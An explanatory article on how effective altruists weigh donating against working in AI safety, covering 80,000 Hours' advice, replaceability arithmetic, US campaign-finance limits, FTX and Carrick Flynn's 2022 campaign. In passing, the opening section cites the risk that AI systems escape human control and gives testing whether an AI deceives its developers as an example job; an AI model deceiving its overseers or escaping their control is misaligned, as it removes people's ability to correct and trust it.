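# Effective altruist reasoning about political donations and careers in AI safety

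## What effective altruists weigh when they choose between giving and working

Effective altruism is a research field and a social movement. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *What is effective altruism?* defines it as using evidence and reason to find out how to benefit others as much as possible, and acting on the answer. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's website, tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries have applied the idea, most often through their careers and donations. Members who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) have argued for years over whether careers or donations do more good. Since 2025, many of them have also asked whether to give to political candidates.

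The definition leaves open how much anyone ought to give up. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill writes that the maximising applies only to the resources a person has already decided to devote to others. He led the drafting of the Centre's definition, and 80 percent of the movement's leaders who answered a 2015 survey wanted no duty of sacrifice in it. How much a person gives up is harder to separate from how well she uses it when she chooses a career than when she donates money. An engineer who moves to a nonprofit at half the pay changes both, so a comparison of jobs also needs an assumption about what she is willing to live on.

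To choose among the world's problems, effective altruists usually ask how large a problem is, how much progress extra effort could make (tractability), and how little attention it already gets (neglectedness). Their case for putting AI first starts with scale. The leading companies aim to build systems that match or exceed people at every task, and *Effective altruism in depth* cites arguments and expert surveys indicating that they will more likely than not succeed this century, along with many forecasts that they will do so within a decade. Such systems could speed up technological progress enormously, but they could also leave power with a tiny elite or escape human control. Longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, give the risk extra weight because every later generation would live with the result. Effective altruists also consider the problem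 neglected, because a few thousand researchers work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems further human values, while hundreds of thousands or more work on making the systems more powerful.

Tractability has the least evidence behind it. The AI achievements that *Effective altruism in depth* lists are a best-selling book, a research centre at Berkeley, some research agendas, and alignment teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Nobody has measured how much these efforts lowered the risk. For malaria, the same introduction gives an average cost of about $5,500 to save a child's life with insecticide-treated bednets, so $60,000 would save about eleven children. A donor who chooses AI safety gives up this fairly well-measured benefit for one that may be far larger but that no one can check. Many effective altruists fund bednets or animal welfare instead.

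### The terms of the choice

Someone who puts AI first can act on that priority in several ways. *Earning to give* means taking a well-paid job mainly to donate much of the income, like a trader who gives half her salary to AI safety groups. *Direct work* is work on the problem itself, such as testing whether an AI system deceives its developers. *Policy work* is work in or around government to change law, regulation or official decisions, such as a congressional aide drafting a bill on reporting AI accidents.

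Effective altruists compare giving and working by asking what would have happened without the person. *Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would happen otherwise, so a donor who pays for a conference that another sponsor was about to fund has almost none. *Replaceability* is the extent to which someone else would do nearly the same work if a person declined the job. If forty strong candidates apply for a research post, the one who gets it is probably highly replaceable.

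Effective altruists also consider how a choice will affect their later years. *Career capital* is the skills, credentials, contacts, reputation and savings that help a person achieve more later. For example, someone who spends two years on the staff of a Senate committee gains contacts that help in the next job, even if the committee achieved little. According to a topic page on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, this capital is most valuable to people early in their careers, because they have the most years left to use it. *Option value* is the value of keeping a future choice open. An engineer who takes a year's unpaid leave instead of resigning, for instance, keeps the option of returning to her job. The two overlap when a skill or credential is useful in many kinds of job. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit careers adviser whose emphasis shifted over the years from earning to give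 towards jobs in AI. It used to recommend such flexible capital to people unsure of their path, but later gave that advice less prominence.

*Personal fit* is how well a person's abilities and temperament suit a job; a gifted researcher who dreads meetings may make a poor lobbyist. 80,000 Hours gives fit a special place in its model for comparing careers, which a topic page on the EA Forum sets out. In symbols:

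value of a career = personal fit × (role impact + career capital + supportive conditions)

Role impact is the good done in the job itself, and supportive conditions are, roughly, whatever makes the job sustainable. Suppose a policy job scores 10 on the sum in brackets and an engineering job scores 7, but the person's fit is 0.5 for the policy job and 0.9 for the engineering job. Multiplying by fit gives 5 for the policy job and 6.3 for the engineering job, so the engineering job comes out ahead. The scores have no natural unit and people can only guess at them, but multiplying by fit implies that a person who is bad at an important job gets little of its potential value. A later extension of the model adds a person's comparative advantage within the effective altruism community and the effect of the choice on what that community can do in future.

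### An engineer with an invented job offer

The numbers in this example are invented. An engineer at a software company donates $60,000 a year to an AI safety organisation, which then offers her a research post. She would live on the same amount in either job and could donate nothing from the lower research salary. The organisation thinks that a year of the runner-up's work would be worth as much as a $300,000 donation, after the salary is paid. The engineer's work would be worth 10 percent more, or $330,000.

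If she takes the job, the organisation gets $330,000 worth of work from her. If she declines, it gets $300,000 worth of work from the runner-up and $60,000 from her, or $360,000 in all. On these assumptions she does more good by staying where she is and giving. Comparing only the $330,000 with the $60,000 would wrongly favour the job, because it leaves out the work that the runner-up would have done anyway.

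The calculation assumes that the organisation would certainly have filled the post. Suppose instead that there is a probability *p* that the post would have stayed empty. Write *V* for the value of the runner-up's year and *g* for the fraction by which the engineer is better. If the runner-up would have taken the post, she adds *gV*. If nobody would have taken it, she adds the whole of her work, (1 + *g*)*V*. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is

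(1 − *p*)*gV* + *p*(1 + *g*)*V* = (*g* + *p*)*V*

If *V* is $300,000, the job is better than the donation when *g* + *p* exceeds 0.2. The table shows the result for a few pairs of values, and also for the case where the runner-up goes on to do other useful work.

| Assumption | What she adds by accepting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| She is 10% better; the runner-up would certainly take the post | $30,000 | Donate |
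| She is 20% better; the runner-up would certainly take the post | $60,000 | Equal |
| She is 10% better; there is a 25% chance that the post would stay empty | $105,000 | Take the job |
| She is 10% better; if she accepts, the runner-up does other safety work worth $150,000 | $180,000 | Take the job |

The engineer's salary, skill and donation are almost the same in every row, so whether she should give or work depends mainly on what would happen to the post, and to the runner-up, without her. She cannot observe this before she chooses, though the employer has met both candidates and can make a better guess. People who think that safety organisations struggle to find good staff will therefore tend to favour direct work, while those who think that they turn away many nearly equal applicants will tend to favour giving. The value of the work also matters. If a year of it were worth $1 million,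 *g* + *p* would only have to exceed 0.06.

Her donation raises the same question. If another donor would have covered the organisation's budget, her $60,000 frees that donor's money for something else, and the value of her gift is the value of whatever that money funds instead. A one-year comparison also omits career capital and option value. A year of safety research might qualify her for much better work in the second year, or she might find that it suits her badly after her old employer has filled her job.

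### What US law lets a political donor do

Donors can also give to politicians. Someone who thinks legislation will determine how AI companies behave may want to help elect the legislators. US law limits how much she can give them and requires her name to be recorded. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) administers the rules for federal campaigns, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) administers those for tax-exempt groups.

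An individual may give a candidate's campaign up to $3,500 per election in the 2025-26 cycle, according to the FEC's *Contribution limits*. The primary, in which a party chooses its nominee, and the general election count separately, so one person can give a candidate up to $7,000 across the two. Donors call these direct gifts *hard money*. The limit applies from November 6, 2024 to November 3, 2026 (Stoetzer, 2025, *Contribution limits for 2025-2026*, an FEC notice), and the FEC adjusts it for inflation only in odd-numbered years. The engineer's $60,000 would cover the full $7,000 for eight candidates, with $4,000 left over. Because a billionaire faces the same limit for each candidate, some donors argue that people with moderate sums to give have an unusual opportunity here.

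A donor can give the full $7,000 before the primary. A candidate who wins the primary may spend leftover primary money on the general election. A candidate who loses has 60 days to refund the money given for the general election, or to redesignate or reattribute it as the rules allow, and may not use it to pay primary debts. So in a race that the primary decides, only the first $3,500 of each gift can help the candidate win.

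US citizens and permanent residents (green card holders) may give. The FEC's *Individual contributions to federal candidates and committees* (2020) explains that other foreign nationals may not, which excludes a large part of the international effective altruism movement. Individuals under contract to the federal government may not give either, though their spouses may. Minors may give their own money if they freely choose to. The limit applies to each person, so a couple can give one candidate $14,000 between them, but no one may exceed it by funding a gift in someone else's name.

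Some people who hope to work in government hold back from donating because an official can look up which party a job applicant has supported. Campaigns must identify everyone who gives more than $200 in an election cycle, and must ask those donors for their address, occupation and employer. Some campaigns list smaller gifts too, and an online platform that is itself a registered political committee must disclose every gift it passes on, whatever the amount. The FEC publishes these reports within 48 hours of receiving them, though the law forbids anyone to use the donors' names for fundraising or commerce. If a campaign later corrects an entry, the original report stays on the public record.

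A *super PAC* is a political action committee that may raise unlimited sums for independent election spending but may not give to candidates or coordinate its advertising with them, according to the FEC's *Registering as a Super PAC*. Corporations and unions may fund one as freely as individuals, but foreign nationals and federal contractors may not contribute, according to the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*. Super PACs report their donors to the FEC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* notes that the original source of the money can stay hidden because the reported donor may be another organisation.

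One such organisation is the *501(c)(4) group*, named after a section of the tax code and meant to promote social welfare. The IRS allows these groups to lobby as their main activity and campaign as a secondary one. They generally need not name their donors in public. Since 2020, according to Inside Political Law's *Reporting Donors' Names to IRS No Longer Required for Certain Nonprofits* (2020), they no longer send the names to the IRS either, though they must keep them on file in case of an examination. A donor who wants to support AI legislation without appearing in a public database can therefore fund a 501(c)(4) group, but the donation will help any one candidate much less directly.

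An effective altruist who has put years of savings into a *donor-advised fund*, and taken the tax deduction, cannot later give that money to a political candidate. The IRS defines such a fund as an account at a 501(c)(3) organisation, the legal form of most US charities. The charity legally controls the money, and the donor can only advise on where it goes. The IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations* bars these charities from making any contribution to a campaign.

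| Where the money goes | Limit on one person's gift | What it can do for a candidate | Donor named in public | Tax-deductible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's campaign | $3,500 per election | The campaign spends it directly | Yes, above $200 per cycle | No |
| Super PAC | None | Independent spending only | Yes, above $200 per year | No |
| 501(c)(4) group | None | Some campaign activity, if it is not the main activity | Generally no | No |
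| Donor-advised fund | None | Nothing | Generally no | Yes |

An individual may also give up to $44,300 a year to a national party committee. On June 30, 2026, in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. FEC*, the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what a party may spend in coordination with its candidates (FEC, *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional*, 2026). The ruling did not change the limits on individuals, according to the law firm Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026). It also does little for a donor who cares about one candidate. If she earmarks a gift to the party for that candidate, it counts towards her $3,500 limit for that candidate, and if she does not, the party decides which candidates benefit.

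## 80,000 Hours and the move from earning to give to AI jobs

The engineer in the hypothetical job offer had to guess what would happen to the research post if she didn't take it. 80,000 Hours has changed its advice to people in her position over the years, because its staff changed their minds about how easily employers can replace good workers and whether good causes lack money or people more. MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded the organisation in Oxford in 2011 (Todd has also given the year as 2012) and named it after the number of hours in a typical career. In its early years, the public knew it mainly for promoting earning to give.

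### MacAskill's case for the lucrative career

MacAskill (2014) gave the fullest statement of the early view in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, a philosophy paper about which careers a person has most altruistic reason to choose, leaving aside whether anyone has a duty to choose them. In his example, a graduate named Sophie can either work as a doctor for a charity in the developing world, at an average of $50,000 a year, or take a lucrative job at $150,000, give away two thirds of it and live on the same $50,000. MacAskill thought she would do far more good in the lucrative job, although most guides to ethical careers would recommend the charity.

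MacAskill based part of his case on the gap in pay. Sophie's $100,000 a year would pay for two charity workers, one to do the work she would have done and one more. She could also give the money to any charity, whereas a charity worker can only help the one that hires her. MacAskill cited an estimate that the best health programmes in poor countries do 60 times as much good per dollar as the median one, so a donor who chooses well can do more good than a worker at an ordinary charity, even with a modest gift. He also argued that Sophie should expect to change her mind about the most important cause over the next 30 years, and that redirecting a donation is much easier than moving from a career in poverty relief to one in green technology.

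The rest of the argument rests on replaceability. Many people compete for charity jobs, so if Sophie would save ten lives a week and the runner-up nine, she saves only one extra life a week by taking the job. Someone would replace her in the high-paying job too, but that person would probably give little away, so almost all of her donations are extra.

MacAskill thought that these advantages multiply. Let *n* be the number of charity workers her donations pay for, *r* the cost-effectiveness of the charity she funds compared with the one she would have worked for, and *s* the share of the good done in her charity job that would have happened without her. Then

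good done by donating ÷ good done by working = *n* × *r* ÷ (1 − *s*)

He guessed, conservatively in his view, that a typical graduate could donate enough to fund two workers at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would otherwise work for, and that half of the good she would do in that job would have happened without her. On those figures, she would do 40 times as much good by donating (2 × 10 ÷ 0.5).

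Most of the 40 comes from the tenfold difference between charities. But an effective altruist can be as selective about where she works as about where she gives, and if Sophie can work for the charity she would fund, the ratio falls to 4. The other two guesses assume that charities can easily find good staff. If they cannot, her donations might get the charity only half a worker as good as she is, and only 10 percent of the good she would do there might happen without her. The ratio would then be 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56, and she should take the charity job.

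### Harmful jobs, lost motivation and doubts about replacement

MacAskill also made the bolder claim that it is often better to give from a morally controversial career than from a harmless one that pays less. In his example, if Sophie turns down a job at an oil company, another engineer will take it and the company will emit the same amount of carbon dioxide. If she accepts, she makes nobody worse off and her donations help people. Speculating on wheat is a harder case, because a different trader would hurt different people, but MacAskill thought that a large enough benefit could justify harm that the trader foresees but does not intend. He pointed to Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and spent the proceeds on saving 1,200 Jews. Schindler is an awkward model for a graduate, though, because he deliberately ran his factories badly, and few oil engineers could do that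 for long. MacAskill did not extend the argument to careers such as drug dealing or contract killing.

80,000 Hours gave up this line of reasoning in 2015. In its article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, Todd objected that it is wrong to shoot a man even if a hitman is about to shoot him anyway. Harmful work can also damage a person's character and reputation, or encourage others to do the same.

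A person who takes a high-paying job in order to donate may later stop donating. She may burn out in work she hates, or gradually adopt the values of her rich colleagues. MacAskill suggested remedies such as joining a community of people with the same aims, announcing the plan in public or even signing a legally binding deed. He accepted that these risks lower the donations a person should expect to make, but he blamed them on weakness of will and thought the core of his argument still held. Someone choosing a career still has to take the risks into account when she estimates how much she will give. According to 80,000 Hours' current guide, *Earning to give*, many people have kept to their plans over the past decade with the help of such measures, but the guide gives no figure for how many did not.

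The objection that most changed the organisation's advice concerned replaceability. Todd (2012) had already argued in his thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, that comparing a worker with the runner-up is too simple. The runner-up takes another job, which displaces someone else, and so on down a chain, so a full account has to include what changes at every step.

By 2015 Todd also had more practical doubts. An employer may find nobody else suitable at the same salary, and many employers say that their top candidate is much better than the next. If a person's work does a lot of good, her contribution is still large even if half of that good would have happened without her. Todd still thought that replaceability favoured donors somewhat, because so few people give away 30 percent or more of their income. But he considered it a weak reason to earn to give, compared with an unusual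 talent for making money or the freedom to redirect donations. He apologised for the misleadingly simple version of the argument that 80,000 Hours had sometimes presented, and worried that it had put people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself.

### The 2015 statement

In July 2015, 80,000 Hours said only a small proportion of people should earn to give in the long term. MacAskill had taken what he called a straw poll of four staff members, including himself. He asked what share of altruistic graduates from good universities, if open to any career, should aim to earn to give in the long term, "at this point in time, and on the margin". They answered 10, 15, 15 and 20 percent. "On the margin" limits the question to the next few people choosing a career, given what everyone else was already doing.

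MacAskill's main reason was that effective altruist organisations were reporting a greater shortage of talent than of money. Some people who earned to give could already pay several salaries each. Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, meant to spend most of its billions over the next 30 to 40 years and would need capable people to spend the money well. AI safety research, a tiny field two years earlier, now had millions of dollars from Elon Musk and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. MacAskill added that the shortage of people might be temporary, because a field as small as AI safety could later find uses for much more money.

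He also regretted how he had promoted earning to give. 80,000 Hours had often used it in its marketing and let journalists focus on it. He had not foreseen that people would remember it and forget the rest of the advice. He still thought far too few people outside effective altruism considered it.

Some members of the movement thought that 80,000 Hours had moved too far away from earning to give. One of them thought the share of people who should earn to give was closer to 50 percent, and perhaps as high as 80. At one of the movement's conferences, only about 10 percent of people planned to earn to give in the long term, already below the staff's figure of 15 percent. 80,000 Hours also informally surveyed organisations there, which said that on average they were only slightly more short of people than of money.

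### Pricing an employee in donations

80,000 Hours then tried to measure the shortage. According to its post on the EA Forum, it surveyed leaders from 17 organisations in August 2017 at the EA Leaders Forum, a meeting of the movement's leaders. The sample left out some groups that effective altruists often fund, including the Against Malaria Foundation and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. For the key question, 80,000 Hours asked each leader to think of a typical recent hire, junior or senior, and say how much money the organisation would need to receive today to make up for that person stopping work, there or anywhere else, for the next three years.

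In 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?*, the median answer for a junior hire was $250,000, and about a third of respondents answered more than $500,000. For a senior hire, some answered more than $10 million. When 80,000 Hours (2018) repeated the exercise, the typical answers were again several hundred thousand dollars for a junior hire and more than a million for a senior one. Half of the leaders would have given up two suitable hires in two years' time to keep their latest one.

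Readers found this hard to reconcile with the organisations' hiring. They might have expected employers who valued a junior employee at $250,000 on top of her salary to hire faster, but together the organisations had hired only some 30 to 50 people in the previous year, and they sometimes turned away applicants who looked well qualified.

The question was also ambiguous, because a leader might imagine the job staying unfilled for three years or assume that she would soon hire the runner-up. Suppose that a junior hire is worth $250,000 over three years compared with leaving the job unfilled, and that the runner-up would do two thirds as much good. If the runner-up would otherwise be hired, the person who accepts the job adds only about $83,000. The engineer who donates $60,000 a year would give $180,000 over the same period, so she should take the job if it would otherwise stay unfilled and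 keep donating if the runner-up would fill it.

Other things could have pushed the answers up. When a new employee leaves, the organisation loses the time senior staff spent finding and training her, which raises the value of keeping her without making the next applicant any more valuable. An organisation that already has all the money it can use will also put an enormous dollar value on an employee, because another dollar does little for it. The leaders also gave their answers without having to hand over any money. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* considers four explanations, including that the estimates were simply wrong, and does not settle on any of them.

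Leaders of organisations in the movement answered clearer questions in 2024. On average, they valued their first choice for a junior post at about $272,000 more than leaving it empty, but only $89,000 more than hiring their second choice. For a senior post, the averages were $1.45 million and $455,000. By these estimates, an organisation would still get about two thirds of the value of filling a post if its first choice turned it down. These are still guesses by a small group of employers, but an applicant can compare the lower figures with what she would otherwise donate.

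### The collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX with the stated goal of earning to give, and 80,000 Hours once featured him in its guide to the idea. His fortune grew to billions of dollars, which strengthened the view that effective altruists had plenty of money and too few people to spend it well. In 2022 his FTX Future Fund began making large grants, with AI safety among its priorities, and he also put money into elections, including Carrick Flynn's campaign for Congress.

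FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, with billions of dollars in customer money missing. The Future Fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund probably couldn't pay many of the grants it had promised. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. Groups that had planned to hire with FTX money had to find other donors, and for them money became the more urgent shortage.

The collapse also weakened one of the reasons 80,000 Hours gave in 2015 for discouraging earning to give, which was that very rich donors would cover most of what the movement needed. Some members had warned for years that depending on one or two such donors was risky. Three hundred engineers each giving $60,000 a year would raise $18 million annually, far less than FTX's founder seemed able to give, but they would be very unlikely to all stop at once.

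80,000 Hours now recommends earning to give only in jobs that are neutral or good for the world. It tells readers almost never to do harm for the sake of a greater good, and warns that anyone who thinks they are the exception is almost certainly wrong. The organisation says it felt betrayed by Bankman-Fried and ashamed of having promoted him. It is now unsure how much to encourage people to try to become extremely rich so they can give more. It says those who do try should choose advisers willing to challenge them, set up formal checks on their companies, and plan early to share decisions about the money.

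### The 2025 turn to AI

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it kept publishing and advising on many others. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that its new work would concentrate on helping the world through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Its staff thought AGI might come soon, few people were working on the risks, and there was still time to influence the outcome before governments settled the laws.

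When 80,000 Hours first announced the change in March 2025, it said companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030. In 2026 it changed the wording to "within the next decade". Its staff now think AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though they give neither period more than a 50% chance.

The change affected the podcast, which had covered all sorts of subjects, more than the advising service, which already gave priority to people interested in AI. 80,000 Hours stopped planning new articles on topics that do not help AI go well, but kept older articles online. It also set a higher bar for listing jobs unrelated to that goal on its job board and expanded its search for candidates to recommend to employers. The organisation said that its values had not changed and that not everyone who wants to do good should work on AI. It called the move a bet and acknowledged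 that other causes would now get less attention. It pointed readers to Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers, which still advise on those causes.

A person who accepts this view of AI has less reason to earn to give than Sophie did. Sophie could expect to change her mind about causes over 30 years, so she benefited from having money she could redirect. If the next ten years matter most and the cause is already clear, that flexibility is worth less, and so is a salary that will peak when she is fifty. But the short timeline is also a reason against spending years training for direct work. 80,000 Hours suggests that people check whether their plans would produce results in time, given their own best guess about when AGI will arrive.

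### Money, people and skills in 2026

The current 80,000 Hours guide still recommends that some people earn to give, which typically means donating 20 to 50 percent of their salary. 80,000 Hours thinks this suits someone who is good at well-paid work and has no equally promising way to work on a problem directly, or who already has a well-paid job and does not want to leave it. It makes most sense for causes that need money more than staff. The guide also suggests asking an organisation whether it would rather hire someone or receive, say, $30,000 a year from them.

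AI safety as a whole no longer seems short of money. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, donors gave the field about $9 million in 2017. In 2025 Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave more than $400 million on its own, and it planned to spend more than $1 billion in 2026. Funding may grow much further. In a forecast cited by 80,000 Hours, Nan Ransohoff estimates that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give between $37 billion and $100 billion a year to all causes once the two companies go public.

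Grantmakers, the people who find projects and decide which to fund, are scarcer. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, says that a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, at least 500 times what the engineer donates. If the organisation hires one fewer grantmaker, he says, that money usually sits in an account for another year. On his account, then, much of a new grantmaker's contribution is getting the money spent a year sooner, and how much that matters depends on how soon AGI arrives. Muehlhauser is describing jobs at his own organisation, which is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, and the guide's author discloses that he used to work there.

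Even so, few people can get these jobs. Funders look for knowledge of AI safety together with professional experience and good judgement about people, and there is little formal training. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* describes work that could supply more such people, such as running fellowships and matching newcomers with mentors. The leaders who put a price on their hires in 2024 expected to need leadership, management, media skills and knowledge of government most over the next five years. They also wanted money, and said that their organisations could together make good use of another $86 million within a year. A skill can be scarce even if there are few jobs for it. One British lobbyist with five or six years' experience reported seeing only one or two openings in AI safety after months of looking.

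Money may be scarcest in political work. Most private foundations and donor-advised funds cannot give much to 501(c)(4) groups, and Coefficient Giving has been cautious about politically charged advocacy. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025. Eight of the largest technology companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of that year, though not all of it concerned AI. The engineer's $60,000 is about 0.015 percent of what Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2025, but it would have paid for almost a fifth of the lobbying by the Center's political arm. Some donors conclude that people like her should fund advocacy or candidates, even without a tax deduction. Others reply that charities campaigning publicly about the dangers of AI are just as short of money, because most large funders dislike such advocacy whatever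 its legal form.

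## Carrick Flynn's 2022 campaign for Congress

Effective altruists had little experience funding candidates when Carrick Flynn ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022. His campaign focused on preventing pandemics and hardly mentioned AI. But it became the precedent for later donations to candidates who want to regulate AI, and many of the arguments about those donations first appeared in the debate over why he lost.

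### A movement wary of party politics

In October 2020, a member of the EA Forum posted about ways to help Democrats in that year's US elections. Within twelve hours other members had downvoted the post almost to zero, and its author took it down. The same member argued in *When does it make sense to support/oppose political candidates on EA grounds?* that the movement had good reasons to oppose Donald Trump, among them that his administration had disbanded the agency responsible for pandemic preparedness and halted funding for the World Health Organization. The member thought taking sides was unlikely to split the movement because fewer than 1 percent of respondents to its 2019 survey called themselves right-wing, and suggested that an independent panel could review candidates much as grantmakers review applications.

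One critic compared effective altruists to a few people with scalpels joining a machine-gun fight. The critic argued that they usually get results as technical experts whom nobody has a reason to oppose, and that if one party took up their causes, the other might start opposing bills that would once have passed quietly. Another critic feared that as people came to associate the movement with one party, members who disagreed would leave, strengthening the association. This second critic also wanted Trump to lose, so the dispute was about the movement's role rather than who should win.

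In 2021 the discussion turned to what small donors could achieve. Large donors were already paying for most of the movement's projects, so another few thousand dollars added little. But the law capped each person's gift to a candidate, then at $2,900 per election, and *There's a role for small EA donors in campaign finance* argued that this gave small donors an unusual advantage. For 45 days before a primary, broadcasters must charge candidates their lowest advertising rate, while super PACs often pay three to ten times as much. The post also argued that early gifts are especially useful because journalists and political groups treat early fundraising as a sign that a candidate can win. It conceded that money and victory are only loosely linked. Michael Bloomberg spent more than $500 million of his own money on the 2020 Democratic presidential primary and lost.

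### The case for giving to Flynn

Flynn grew up in poverty in Vernonia, Oregon, and lost his home in a flood as a child. He studied at the University of Oregon and Yale Law School before starting a career in AI policy, according to *Independent Expenditures for Congressional Candidate Carrick Flynn Approach $6 Million* (2022), a report in the Portland newspaper Willamette Week. He also worked on health programmes in India and helped set up the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, then turned to pandemic policy during Covid-19. In January 2022 he entered the Democratic primary for Oregon's new 6th district, which covers Salem and some of Portland's suburbs. The seat had no incumbent and leaned Democratic.

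The best-known appeal to donors was *The best $5,800 I've ever donated (to pandemic prevention)* (ASB, 2022), published in February. ASB is Andrew Snyder-Beattie, a close friend of Flynn's who led Open Philanthropy's pandemic grantmaking but wrote in a personal capacity. President Biden had proposed a $65 billion plan to prevent pandemics, but Congress had funded almost none of it. Snyder-Beattie thought the plan had supporters in Congress but nobody who treated it as a core issue. Flynn promised to have one member of his staff work on it full-time.

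The campaign hoped to raise $1 million for the primary. Snyder-Beattie assumed that it would eventually raise the money anyway, so the benefit of giving early was that Flynn could stop telephoning donors and spend the time on voters and policy. He guessed that this would free more than 250 hours and raise Flynn's chance of winning by more than 2 percentage points. The price of a whole victory, at that rate, was

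$1,000,000 ÷ 0.02 = $50 million

A donor should therefore give if Flynn's election would do more good than $50 million in donations elsewhere. On the same figures, one gift of $2,900 had about a 1 in 17,000 chance of changing the result. The other half of the $5,800 was for the general election.

To estimate the benefit, Snyder-Beattie supposed that electing Flynn would create a 1 in 500 chance of eventually getting something like the $65 billion plan through Congress, which gives an expected $130 million of pandemic spending. He warned that each extra dollar of such spending does less good than the last, though he doubted that this would cut the value more than tenfold. But a tenfold cut would leave only $13 million, so on the most cautious reading of his numbers, the plan alone did not justify the donation. He also noted that Congress had spent almost $5 trillion in the previous year, 100,000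 times his $50 million threshold. That comparison is of little use in estimating the value of electing Flynn, because a new member has almost no control over total spending.

Readers' estimates of Flynn's chance of winning the primary ranged from about 5 to 50 percent. Zach Stein-Perlman, who called himself an elections junkie, gave the lowest estimate because Flynn was unknown in the district and faced state politicians with local endorsements. He later decided that donating was highly effective in expectation, but still preferred giving to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce long-term risks. More optimistic readers pointed to Flynn's life story, campaign team and early fundraising. When one reader asked how similar outsiders had fared, another cited Cenk Uygur, a media host who had moved to a California district to run for Congress, spent $1.7 million and won about 6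 percent of the vote.

Oliver Habryka objected to the tone of the appeal in a comment on ASB's post. He thought it read like marketing, and he expected people who knew something bad about Flynn to keep quiet. Ryan Carey's top comment had already advised readers to think twice before posting about the race, because local journalists might pick up what they wrote. Carey explained that he was asking for political tact and did not want to silence critics. Habryka thought Flynn would probably be a much better member of Congress than most, but he complained that an equally enthusiastic post could have appeared about a weak candidate, so readers learned little from the enthusiasm.

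Flynn's campaign raised $1,147,786, according to ProPublica's *Carrick Flynn For Oregon* (2022), which draws on FEC filings. ProPublica's *PAC Contributions to Carrick Flynn For Oregon in the 2022 cycle* (2022) lists only $6,000 from political action committees. By one estimate, individual effective altruists gave about $900,000, or almost four fifths of the total. Nobody can confirm this from the filings, because they do not record why people gave.

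### Bankman-Fried's super PAC and the result

The first donors thought they were helping a small campaign that was short of money. On February 22, less than three weeks after the appeal, the super PAC Protect Our Future reported its first spending on advertisements for Flynn. Sam Bankman-Fried had founded the PAC and supplied most of its money. The PAC spent $10,452,690 supporting Flynn and $935,705 opposing his main rival, Andrea Salinas, according to ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac Independent Expenditures* (2022). All the spending against Salinas came in the last week of the campaign.

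Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn Are All Backed* (2022) reported that no single PAC had ever spent so much on a candidate in a House primary. It also traced the funding of the two other PACs that supported him. Justice Unites Us, a new group meant to help Asian Americans in politics, spent $846,000 on Flynn, who is white. Its only donor was Protect Our Future, which it did not have to disclose until three days after the vote because it started spending in April. The House Majority PAC, which is close to House Democratic leaders, had received $6 million from Bankman-Fried.

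A rival's campaign manager accused Flynn of breaking the rule against coordinating with a super PAC. Flynn's website linked to videos and photographs that anyone could use in an advertisement. His campaign produced evidence against the charge, according to Willamette Week's *Congressional Campaign Alleges Super PAC and Democratic Candidate for Oregon’s New Seat* (2022).

Flynn came second out of nine candidates in the primary on May 17. Salinas received 26,101 votes, or 36.8 percent, and Flynn received 13,052, or 18.4 percent, according to Oregon's *May 17, 2022, Primary Election Abstract of Votes* (2022). By one count, outside groups spent $12.3 million supporting Flynn and $1.7 million supporting Salinas. That comes to about $945 per vote for Flynn and $65 per vote for Salinas. Salinas won the seat in November and still holds it.

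### Why the money did not win

Many effective altruists concluded that a local record would have helped Flynn more than additional advertising. Salinas was a state representative who had helped draw the district's boundaries, and Senator Elizabeth Warren had endorsed her (Associated Press, 2022). Flynn had never held office and had moved back to Oregon only in 2020. Opponents pointed out that he had voted in just two of the previous thirty elections, though he had lived abroad for much of that time.

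A local Democratic organiser told forum readers that Flynn remained a mystery to voters even though his advertisements sometimes appeared three times in an hour of television. His website credited him with directing a billion dollars to health programmes, and voters asked her what he had actually done. She counted fewer than ten donations to him from Oregonians outside his family, compared with more than 750 to Salinas. She had worked with other Democrats in the area and was hardly neutral, but donors could have looked up the same donation records before the vote.

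Others blamed the source of the money. Flynn seems to have cared little about cryptocurrency, but his opponents and some local journalists presented him as the industry's candidate. They focused much less on his ties to effective altruism, his veganism or his published work on superintelligent AI. Sinhababu (2022), a philosopher who had donated to Flynn, defended the funding because he considered Bitcoin a useless bubble and was glad to see its profits go to preventing pandemics. Voters who had never heard of Flynn had less reason to trust a billionaire's motives.

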